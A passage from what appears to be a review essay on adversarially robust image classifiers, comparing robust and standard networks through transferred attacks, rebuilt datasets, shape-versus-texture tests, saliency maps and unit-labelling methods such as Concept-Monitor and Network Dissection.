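In the first two rows of the table, the standard network correctly classified 69.2% of the pictures rebuilt with the budget-1/2 robust network, while the robust network did no better than guessing on pictures rebuilt with a standard network. The standard network therefore seems to use much of what the robust network uses, plus something that the robust network does not use. This fits a difference in how the networks weight features better than it fits two networks with nothing in common.

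Springer and colleagues suggest that robust features are more universal, meaning that separately trained networks are more likely to share them. The standard network they tested scored highest, at 83.7%, on pictures rebuilt with a barely robust network (budget 1/32), and only 58.3% on pictures rebuilt with another standard network. I think this comparison is less clear than it looks, because matching a standard network's activations takes only small changes. The rebuilt picture still mostly shows the unrelated picture it started from, which may lower the tested network's score.

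The attacks that Springer and colleagues transferred between networks don't have this problem. They made adversarial examples aimed at a particular class and tried them on standard networks with other architectures. Examples made on a standard network mostly failed, while those made on a slightly robust network, adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of about 1/16, worked far better. If standard networks didn't use the slightly robust network's features, its examples should have transferred worse than the standard network's.

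### Fine detail moved to another picture

If a non-robust feature were a self-contained pattern, it should keep its effect when moved to another picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Natural Jammers*, using fine detail in ImageNet pictures. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one (ℓ2 budget 1) on the 50,000 unaltered validation pictures. Both networks classified 66.1% of the pictures correctly, only the standard network was right on 10.0%, and only the robust network was right on 4.3%.

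The standard network's extra features may be causing its mistakes on the 4.3% of pictures. When the experimenters filtered out the finest detail, the standard network got 31.8% of these pictures right. They also took the fine detail from such a picture and added it to the coarse content of a picture that both networks classify correctly. The standard network gave the combined picture the first picture's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs, although putting a picture's own fine detail back preserved the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

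So the fine detail has its effect only together with the coarse shapes around it, roughly as entanglement predicts. But neither half of the experiment is conclusive. The standard network's accuracy on the 4.3% starts at zero because of how those pictures were selected, so altering them can only raise it. And the detail may fail to transfer because the coarse content of an easy picture outweighs it.

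### A mixture that counts as non-robust

The definition of a non-robust feature has its own problem. In Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, the features are weighted sums of pixels, for which robustness has an exact formula. Let a be the list of weights, and scale the feature so that its variance is 1. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the usefulness left after the worst perturbation is

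$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a}$$

where σ_a is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before scaling. A feature is therefore more robust if it measures a direction in which pictures vary a lot. Goh split CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into such directions (their singular vectors) and found that the ones describing fine detail were both less robust and less useful. No single direction was clearly useful and non-robust, so he had to build such features by combining directions.

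One way to make a useful, non-robust feature is to add up many non-robust features that are each nearly useless, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. The other is to mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, non-robust one. For example, if a direction has standard deviation 10 and usefulness 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower its usefulness by only 0.05. If a second direction, uncorrelated with the first, has standard deviation 0.1 and usefulness 0, the same attacker can lower its usefulness by 5. A mixture that gets 98% of its variance from the first direction and 2% from the second still has usefulness of about 0.495, but the attacker can lower it by about 0.71. The mixture is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition, even though everything useful in it is robust.

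Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that they can't explain the experiment with shifted targets. If the features were mixtures, the attack would flip only the useless part. A new network trained on the attacked pictures would then connect the useful part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary test pictures, but the network in the experiment did not fail.

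This is a good argument that some useful features are non-robust. Standard networks could still contain mixtures, though, and a network that relied on the mixture above would be easy to fool. Adversarial training could then make it robust by removing the 2%, an effect known in one theory as feature purification. The standard and robust networks would use the same feature, but the robust network's version would be cleaner.

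### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

An adversarial example might also exploit an accident of one network's weights, in which case its perturbation wouldn't contain a useful feature at all. Nakkiran made such examples by adding a term to the attack. Let f be the network under attack, t the target class and y the correct label. He also trained ten other networks f_i on the same task, and looked for a picture within the budget that minimises

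$$L(f,x,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x,y)$$

The first term makes f return the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. A pattern typical of the target class would probably affect all eleven networks, so the second term penalizes it.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the modified attack succeeded on a ResNet-18 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But when Nakkiran showed the pictures to a newly trained ResNet-18, it returned the target class for only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the experiment with shifted targets:

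| Attack used for the training pictures | Test accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the modified attack, the new network learned to match the visible content to the shifted label, so it learned nothing useful for classifying ordinary pictures from the perturbations. Many adversarial examples therefore don't depend on useful features, and a network's fragility doesn't directly measure how many non-robust features it uses.

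Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from features, so fixing the accidental ones wouldn't make a network robust. They had not meant that all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. I think they are right about this.

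The paper's claim that networks trained on shifted targets follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones is less well supported. It held in the paper's own experiment, but the first row of the table shows the opposite. Which kind of feature a network follows more seems to depend on the attack and the network.

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which fragility doesn't depend on which features a network uses. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Black and white are 2 apart, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction for almost any test picture. Brightness is the only useful feature available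 to either the robust or the fragile network, and the two differ in how irregular their decision boundaries are. The task shows that fragility can arise this way, but ordinary photographs have cleaner labels and many more features, so we can't infer from it how common this is.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection to the relabelling experiments. He trained a network on unaltered pictures with entirely wrong labels, and it still generalised to the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with an example in which an earlier network labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, and the next network learns from that label to connect green with frogs.

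A green background is hardly a non-robust feature, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the useful information was non-robust. But the shifted targets follow a fixed rule and don't depend on an earlier network's mistakes, so anything the new network learns from that data about the correct classes must come from the perturbations.

### Usefulness for other learning tasks

All of these experiments train networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ask whether non-robust features are useful for anything else. They trained networks on three tasks that need no labels:

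- Contrastive learning (SimCLR), where the network learns to give similar codes to two altered versions of one picture.
- Masked image modelling (MAE), where it fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion (DDPM), where it removes added noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal codes and tested it on ordinary pictures. The training pictures had been rebuilt with either a robust or a standard network. Since some tasks give better codes than others, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy from original training pictures under the same task. A ratio of 1 means that rebuilding the pictures lost nothing useful.

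On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the tasks was 0.791 for pictures rebuilt with a robust network and 0.307 for those rebuilt with a standard one. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes:

| Learning task | Rebuilt with a robust network | Rebuilt with a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |

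Li and colleagues' conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning, and shouldn't count as real features, seems too strong. A picture rebuilt with a standard network still shows the random picture it started from. Training without labels strongly favors encoding that visible content, which is unrelated to the label, over the faint patterns on top. The low ratios may mean that the network encodes the visible content instead of the faint patterns, even if those patterns do carry information about the classes.

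Their transfer experiments avoid this difficulty because the networks were trained on ordinary images. Adversarial examples transferred well between label-trained networks of different architectures, but poorly between a label-trained ResNet-50 and one trained by contrastive learning. So the brittle patterns a network relies on depend heavily on its training objective. Adversarial training also changes the objective, though less drastically, and may well change those patterns too. Whether the patterns are "real" matters less here, because a standard classifier uses them either way.

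Li and colleagues also attacked networks trained on the robust pictures, using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The lowest robust accuracy across the four tasks was 0.23% when the filter was a label-trained robust network and 1.16% when it was a contrastive one. They infer that robust features alone don't make a network robust, and that something in the network must contribute to its vulnerability. But they assume that the networks learned robust features from the robust pictures, which may not be true.

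### Sorting attacks by whether they move shared features

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many attacks exploit features and how many exploit accidents of the kind Nakkiran made. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. If an attack changes the average output, they infer that it altered features shared by networks trained this way. If the average barely changes, they infer that the attack exploited an accident of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

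In symbols, let f̃ be the averaged output, x the original picture, x' the attacked picture, and JS the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\right)}{\rho}$$

where ρ is the average distance between two unaltered pictures, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. A score of 1 means that the four networks treat the attacked picture as if it really came from the other class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond to the attack.

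To check the score, Crawford and colleagues altered attacked pictures with the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Pictures attacked with ordinary PGD kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to their original label 85.7% of the time. So a low score seems to pick out a different kind of attack, one that these alterations undo more easily. But the score can't distinguish a useful feature from a flaw that all five networks share, and Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and feature-based attacks lie on a continuous scale.

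They give the share of low scores among successful attacks only. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Network | Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
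| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained on robust rebuilt pictures | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Trained on robust rebuilt pictures | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

Small attacks on the standard network mostly exploited bugs, and larger ones almost always changed shared features. At 8/255, bugs make up a far larger share of the adversarially trained network's errors than of the standard one's. This doesn't mean that it has more bugs, because far fewer attacks on it succeed and PGD seems to mostly change features once the budget allows it. As a share of all test pictures, bugs account for at most 9% on the adversarially trained network at 5/255 (42.8% of the 21.2% it got wrong), and up to 38% on the standard network at 3/255.

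Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation had to be to change shared features. The average was 0.013 for the standard network and 0.051 for the adversarially trained one, or about 3 and 13 brightness steps. Adversarial training therefore seems both to make the shared features about four times harder to change and to protect against bugs.

The second effect can occur without the first. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of low scores from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.013. A network can therefore become somewhat more robust while its features remain as fragile as before, so we shouldn't attribute the whole difference between a robust and a standard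 network to features.

### How non-robust features come back

The same scores are also evidence about why networks trained on robust rebuilt pictures are much less robust than adversarially trained ones. At 8/255, attacks on such a network almost always succeeded, but only 9.6% of the successful attacks had low scores. Most should have had low scores if the network had learned only robust features and lacked protection against bugs, as the argument of Li and colleagues might suggest. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged during training. To check this, they did the second round of rebuilding with this network as the filter, and the resulting pictures supported their conclusion. The non-robust features had not fully returned, because at 3/255 the network was still far more robust than the standard one.

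Their explanation is that robust features can consist of many useful non-robust ones, so a dataset can't include the whole without including the parts. A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose 100 detectors each look at a separate patch of a cat, and each gives 0.3 on average when the cat is there. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who concentrates on one patch can lower its detector by 0.5, to −0.2, so each detector is non-robust. To lower all 100, the attacker has to spread the same budget over every patch and can lower each by only 0.05. The average of the detectors falls from 0.3 to 0.25 and is robust. (Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker could change every patch fully at once, so averaging wouldn't help in this way.)

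A robust network could spread its weight evenly over the 100 detectors while a standard network relied on the best five. Both would build their features from the same detectors, but the features would differ by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because the two weighted sums are different functions of the picture. The non-robust features could return because ordinary training doesn't force a network to use all 100 patches, even on pictures that contain them all. Alternatively, the robust network might have no patch detectors and respond to the cat's outline from its first layers on. The results on altered datasets are compatible with both possibilities.

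## Shape, texture and colour, in image tests and in single units

The altered datasets show that standard networks use patterns that robust networks mostly ignore, but not what those patterns look like. A network could recognise a cat by its outline, its colour, the texture of its fur or the sofa behind it. Researchers have tried to separate these clues by changing one of them in the test pictures and measuring how much accuracy each kind of network loses. They have also looked inside the networks for units that respond to each clue.

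### Pictures without texture or without shape

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, altered test pictures in three ways:

- Stylising repaints a picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This changes the local texture and mostly preserves the large outlines.
- Saturating pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1. At the highest level, each of a pixel's three colour values is close to 0 or 1, so only about eight colours remain. Most shading and faint texture disappear, but strong edges stay.
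- Patch-shuffling cuts a picture into a grid of pieces and rearranges them at random. The texture inside each piece survives, but the outline of the object does not.

They tested ResNet-18 networks on Tiny ImageNet and on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. They also tested a network that had only ordinary training and was deliberately underfitted, to bring its clean accuracy closer to the robust network's lower accuracy. The robust network in this table had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Below the first row, each percentage covers only the pictures that the same network classified correctly before they were altered.

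| Test pictures | Caltech-256: standard | Underfitted | Robust | Tiny ImageNet: standard | Underfitted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% | 72.0% | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| Stylised | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 18.8% |
| Saturated, highest level | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 34.0% |
| Shuffled, 2 by 2 | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% | 66.7% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
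| Shuffled, 4 by 4 | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% | 24.9% | 23.6% | 16.1% |

The robust network did better than the standard one when texture was removed and worse when shape was removed, so Zhang and Zhu conclude that robust networks rely more on shape. The saturation result is the strongest evidence because the underfitted network did about as badly as the standard one, so lost accuracy can't explain the robust network's advantage. That advantage also grew with the perturbation budget used in training, with accuracy on saturated Caltech-256 pictures rising from 34.8% at 1/255 to 51.9% at 8/255.

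The stylised pictures are weaker evidence, at least on Caltech-256. Each network started from its own set of pictures, and the robust network's smaller set may have contained easier ones. The standard network classified about 14.0% of all test pictures correctly both before and after stylising, and the robust network about 13.1%. On Tiny ImageNet the robust network still did better on this measure, with about 10% against 5%.

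A fair comparison on shuffled images must also include the underfitted network. On Caltech-256 with 4 by 4 shuffling, the gap between the standard and underfitted networks, neither of which was robust, was more than half the gap between the standard and robust networks. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard and underfitted networks performed almost equally, and the robust network was clearly worse.

None of the alterations removes exactly one clue. Shuffling adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. Saturation wipes out a faint texture if all its values lie on one side of the midpoint, but turns it into a stark pattern if they lie on both sides. When Zhang and Zhu lowered the saturation, which pushes the whole picture towards grey, all the networks lost similar amounts of accuracy, so robust networks don't tolerate every distortion that leaves the outlines in place.

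### Fine and coarse detail

Texture is usually fine and outlines are usually coarse, so the difference between robust and standard networks might be one of scale. Zhang and Zhu split Caltech-256 pictures into high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, and low ones, which carry gradual changes across a picture. Given only the low frequencies, a robust network classified 71.1% of its pictures correctly and the standard network 15.8%. Given only the high frequencies, the robust network classified 3.6% correctly and the standard network 16.5%. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, likewise found that a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet favoured low resolutions and low frequencies.

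But blurring doesn't always favour robust networks. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, applied a Gaussian blur, which softens every edge, to ImageNet pictures. The standard and robust networks lost accuracy together, and the standard one stayed ahead. They then used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removing weak edges but keeping strong ones. After enough rounds, the robust network overtook the standard one.

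Their robust network seems to have needed strong edges as well as coarse content. It was only mildly robust, because they had trained it against a one-step attack with a budget of about 1.3/255. This may be why it handled blur less well than Zhang and Zhu's network handled low frequencies.

### Pictures with conflicting clues

Another kind of test keeps both shape and texture in the picture but makes them conflict, as in a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, showed 1,200 such pictures to standard and robust networks of three architectures and counted how often the label matched the shape or the texture. They trained the robust networks with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

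They also altered ordinary ImageNet pictures. For each architecture they used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, which avoids the problem of different starting sets. The black-and-white pictures in this table have only those two values, the silhouettes contain no texture at all, and the common corruptions are 15 kinds of noise, blur and similar damage:

| Test | AlexNet: standard | Robust | GoogLeNet: standard | Robust | ResNet-50: standard | Robust |
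|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting clues, share following shape | 26.4% | 65.3% | 25.1% | 65.6% | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Scrambled pieces | 34.6% | 16.9% | 49.7% | 31.2% | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Stylised | 6.3% | 9.1% | 13.7% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Black and white | 20.1% | 35.3% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7% | 9.3% | 10.2% | 24.1% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Common corruptions | 35.1% | 44.9% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 56.9% | 48.8% |

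The preference for shape is large and similar in all three architectures, but a preference between two clues doesn't measure how well a network can use shape alone. The first row leaves out between 27% and 44% of the pictures, depending on the network, because the network's label matched neither clue. On silhouettes, the robust ResNet-50 was far better than the standard one but still wrong on more than three-quarters of them.

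In Chen and colleagues' results, the robust networks did better than the standard ones on texture-free pictures, except for GoogLeNet. The robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised pictures and practically the same on black-and-white ones, although Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three kinds. For common corruptions, whether the robust or the standard network does better depends on the architecture.

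A preference for shape isn't specific to robust networks, either. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) substantially reduced the preference for texture without adversarial training, by distorting the colours of the training pictures and adding noise and blur. Random cropping increased it. Chen and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained only on stylised pictures followed shape 81.4% of the time, more than their robust networks did.

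The kind of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu examined a network trained against attacks that shift pixels instead of changing their values. It was no more resistant to ordinary PGD than a standard network. Its saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the decision, differed from the robust network's about as much as a standard network's did.

### What saliency maps add

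The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the score for one class, f_t, with respect to the pixels:

$$S(x) = \nabla_x f_t(x)$$

A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change to it would alter the score a lot. Zhang and Zhu used SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting maps. In the robust networks, the bright pixels lay mainly along the object's contours, even in stylised and saturated pictures. The standard network's maps were noisier. Itazuri and colleagues saw a similar contrast with another gradient method. Their robust network hardly responded to a dog's hair or the fine structure of an insect's wing.

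These gradient maps measure how strongly a network responds to small pixel changes, and adversarial training penalises strong responses to such changes. A cleaner map may therefore be a fairly direct result of the training rather than evidence of which larger patterns the network depends on.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared nine kinds of saliency map on twelve ImageNet networks. They checked, for instance, whether a map's brightest point lay inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Robust networks did significantly better with gradient-based maps. There was no significant difference with maps based on the activations of the last convolutional layer, or with maps made by hiding parts of the picture and observing the network's score.

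Hiding a region changes the picture much more than a gradient step does, so it is probably a better guide to which regions the decision depends on. By that measure, neither kind of network was significantly better at picking out the object. The two could still depend on different regions, and their maps made by hiding regions were less alike than their maps based on the last convolutional layer. The scores are also consistent with the tests of shape and texture, because a cat's fur and its outline lie inside the same box.

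### Colour

If robust networks favour coarse patterns, they might also rely on colour. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, replaced every pixel of a picture with the picture's average colour. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a standard ResNet-18 classified 8.0% of the resulting plain squares correctly, and robust ones between 15.6% and 17.6%. On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%, a standard ResNet-50 classified 0.26% correctly and the most robust one 0.43%, a tiny difference in the same direction.

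They also drew a coloured frame around each picture. On ImageNet, a frame five pixels wide covers less than 9% of the picture, yet it lowered the robust networks' accuracy more than twice as much as the standard networks'. The loss varied more with the frame's colour (red, green, blue or white) in the robust networks than in the standard ones, so colour probably accounts for some of it. The frame's four long, straight edges might also confuse a network that relies on outlines.

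When Itazuri and colleagues reversed the colours of ImageNet pictures, as in a photographic negative, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 32.4%, and a robust one's fell from 71.5% to 23.3%. The standard network kept 43% of its accuracy and the robust one only 33%, though the researchers describe the two losses as similar. Reversal also swaps light and dark, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

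The robust ResNet-50 of Chen and colleagues still classified more than half of the black-and-white pictures correctly, so it works fairly well without colour. Robust networks seem to rely on colour more than standard networks do, but not on colour alone.

### Backgrounds

A network that does not rely on texture may not rely on the object either. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, distinguish core features, which determine the label (a camel's hump), from spurious features, which only occur with it (the sand). They argue that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features.

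Their argument uses a linear model that predicts a number from normally distributed inputs. With weights θ and budget ε, the adversarial loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ is about 0.80, and c₂ is about 0.36. The last term is the size of the weights, measured as the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 budget and as the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget.

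Suppose a core feature has weight 1, and a spurious feature is an exact copy of it in the training data. The model can give each a weight of 0.5 without changing its predictions on that data. Under an ℓ2 budget, this lowers the adversarial loss, because the attacker has to spread the budget over two features and the ℓ2 norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack's effect depends on the sum of the weights, which stays at 1, so the loss doesn't change.

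That changes if the copy has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the copy alone gives the same predictions, and the sum falls from 1 to 0.33. The robust model then does best by dropping the core feature. It will fail when the copy stops matching the core feature, as when a camel stands on grass. In real data the match is imperfect, so training has to balance the gain in robustness against a larger ordinary error.

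This fits the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where adversarial training removed features that were small compared with the perturbation budget. Whether a feature survives depends on its size and how well it agrees with the label, not on whether it belongs to the object. A large area of sand or sky can be a robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five image datasets. The robust networks relied more on backgrounds than standard ones did, and the effect was stronger for ℓ2 training, as the linear model predicts. On one dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, ℓ∞-trained networks still relied fairly strongly on the objects. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's greater variety, which weakens the link between background and label.

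The lost accuracy may explain part of the effect. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced one of the five sets, ImageNet-9, in which objects appear on swapped backgrounds. It found that more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds, according to the summary in *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet networks. Robust networks are less accurate, so we would expect them to rely somewhat more on backgrounds even if robustness itself had no effect. An underfitted standard network, like the one Zhang and Zhu used, would help to separate the effect of robustness from that of lower accuracy.

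*Corner Cases* also cites a finding that reliance on such features depends more on the training data than on the training method. In line with this, *Noise or Signal* found that training a network on pictures with mixed backgrounds made it robust to background changes, though it lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Together with the colour tests, this means that "robust networks use shape" is too narrow a description. Robust networks seem to favour outlines, large patches of colour and backgrounds, which are all coarse, high-contrast patterns that a small perturbation can't easily remove.

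### How Concept-Monitor labels units

So far the evidence concerns the weaker version of the claim, about patterns in the picture. To find out whether the units differ too, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, gave the units of a standard and a robust network labels in ordinary words. The method works as follows:

1. Take a list of concept words, such as "dog", "red" or "striped", and a set of probe pictures. Khan and colleagues used the words and pictures of a dataset called Broden, whose concepts fall into six categories: object, part, scene, texture, material and colour.
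2. Show all the probe pictures to the network and record how strongly each unit responds to each picture.
3. Use CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, to estimate how well each word fits each picture.
4. For each unit n and word i, calculate a similarity between the unit's responses and the word's scores. If a unit responds strongly to the pictures that fit "dog" and weakly to the others, its similarity to "dog" is high.
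5. Give the unit the word with the highest similarity, and call the unit interpretable if that similarity is above a threshold τ.

Khan and colleagues applied this to two ResNet-18 networks that they had trained on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. The standard one reached 94.3% clean accuracy. The robust one, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, reached 83.4%, and 50.0% under PGD. They examined the last group of convolutional layers, whose output leads directly to the class scores:

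| Label of the unit | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Any colour | 2 | 30 |
| Dog | 15 | 1 |
| Car | 11 | 3 |
| Cat | 10 | 3 |

The robust network also had fewer interpretable units for objects, scenes and parts. The two networks had similar kinds of units until about the fifth epoch of training, when they began to diverge. In another experiment, on pictures of places, Khan and colleagues found that the units of a standard network first respond to lines, patterns and textures and only later to objects. They therefore describe the robust network as continuing to rely on colour while the standard network moves on to more complex concepts. They suggest that this may be a major reason for the robust network's lower clean accuracy.

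They discuss and plot only one network of each kind, although they say the observations held across several trained models. Chen and colleagues provide a broader check with Network Dissection, an older method that uses pictures in which people have outlined every object, part and texture. To score a unit against a concept, it divides the area where the unit is active and the concept is present by the area covered by either. If a unit is active at 100 positions, a dog covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The unit is labelled with the concept that scores highest.

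On ImageNet, the robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour units and 34% more texture units than the standard one, but 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer part units. The robust AlexNet had 117% more colour units than the standard one, only 7% more texture units, and 28% fewer object units. Its object units also had simpler labels, with 30 fewer units for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky. The trend towards colour appears with two labelling methods, on two datasets and in several architectures.

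### How colour units fit with less reliance on texture

It is surprising that a network that relies less on texture gains texture units, and colour units don't obviously help it recognise shapes. The colour units are easier to explain, because large areas of colour can be robust while fine texture is not. Suppose one unit measures the average redness of a CIFAR-10 picture, and another measures a fine checkerboard pattern by adding half of the pixels and subtracting the other half. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can move either average by at most 0.031. If two classes differ by 0.2 in average redness and by 0.01 in the checkerboard average, the attack can reverse the second difference but not the first.

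Colour units could also help to detect shapes. A channel keeps a grid of activations, so a unit that responds to brown also marks where the brown area is, and a later layer can respond to the outline of that area. The colour units that Khan and colleagues found can't play this role. A ResNet-18 ends by averaging each channel over all positions and calculating the class scores as weighted sums of those averages, so no later layer could detect an outline. If those units affect the decision, they probably contribute colour itself.

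The rise in texture units may come partly from the available labels. Neither list has a category for shapes. A unit that responds to a curved outline still has to get the name of an object, a texture or something else on the list, and might end up as "spiralled". Chen and colleagues themselves recommend adding labels for single lines and silhouettes. Their mechanism for robustness, smoother weights in the early filters, would also remove fine texture while leaving room for coarse patterns such as stripes. (The average filter was smoother in the robust AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but slightly rougher in the robust ResNet-50.)

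Another explanation is limited capacity. Carletti and colleagues found that the channels of robust networks are more redundant, and suggest that this leaves less capacity for complex concepts, so the networks rely on simple ones such as colour.

### What the labels leave out

The counts depend on several choices. A unit that responds to dogs just below the threshold τ isn't counted. Khan and colleagues varied the threshold for a standard network trained on pictures of places, but report no such check for the robust one. Their probe pictures came from Broden and differ from the small CIFAR-10 pictures the networks were trained on. If robust units match any single word less closely, the method will find fewer dog units even when the network recognises dogs well.

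The robust network almost certainly does not need a unit labelled "dog" to recognise dogs. Its overall clean accuracy is 83.4%, and the class scores come directly from the units that Khan and colleagues labelled. Only one of those 512 units is labelled "dog", so the information about dogs must be spread over units with other labels or none. The counts are therefore better evidence of a change in how the network distributes information over units than of a limited ability to represent the classes.

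A unit's label describes what activates it, not how much it affects the network's decision. The 30 colour units might have small weights in the class scores, or their contributions might cancel out. Carletti and colleagues report that Hermann and colleagues could decode shape accurately even from the hidden layers of networks that tended to classify images by texture.

### Switching off single units

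Chen and colleagues set one channel at a time to zero and again showed the network the pictures with conflicting shape and texture clues. A channel's shape score is the number of pictures that the network had labelled by shape but labelled differently with that channel off. Its texture score is the same count for pictures the network had labelled by texture.

One unit in the standard AlexNet has the texture label "spiralled". Switching it off changed 18 decisions based on shape and 22 based on texture. The unit responds to circular patterns, including wheels and clock faces, and seems to help the network recognise clocks and cars by their shape. On average, the other units with texture labels also affected both kinds of decision. A network can therefore have many texture units and still decide mostly by shape.

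In the standard AlexNet, the texture units' average texture score was almost twice their average shape score, while in the robust AlexNet the two scores were about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust units are mostly generalists, not tied to either shape or texture. But the scores are counts of pictures, and the two networks started with very different numbers of shape and texture pictures.

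The standard AlexNet followed texture in about 74% of the counted pictures and shape in 26%. If switching off a unit affected the same proportion of texture and shape decisions, the unit's texture score would be 2.8 times its shape score. In the robust AlexNet, which followed texture in 35% and shape in 65%, the texture score would be about half the shape score. Relative to these baselines, the texture units affected shape decisions disproportionately often in the standard network and texture decisions disproportionately often in the robust one.

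This is nearly the opposite of what the raw scores suggest. It may only mean that each network made its less usual decisions by smaller margins, so they were easier to overturn. The experiment still shows that units with texture labels contribute to decisions about shape, but it doesn't establish that robust units are more general than standard ones.

It also does not show what the late colour units do in a robust network. Testing that would require switching off all 30 together, since other units might compensate for the loss of one, and comparing the damage with that from switching off 30 other units with similar activations. If the colour units matter because of colour, the damage should be greatest on pictures where colour is the main clue to the class.

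## Which units an attack changes most, layer by layer

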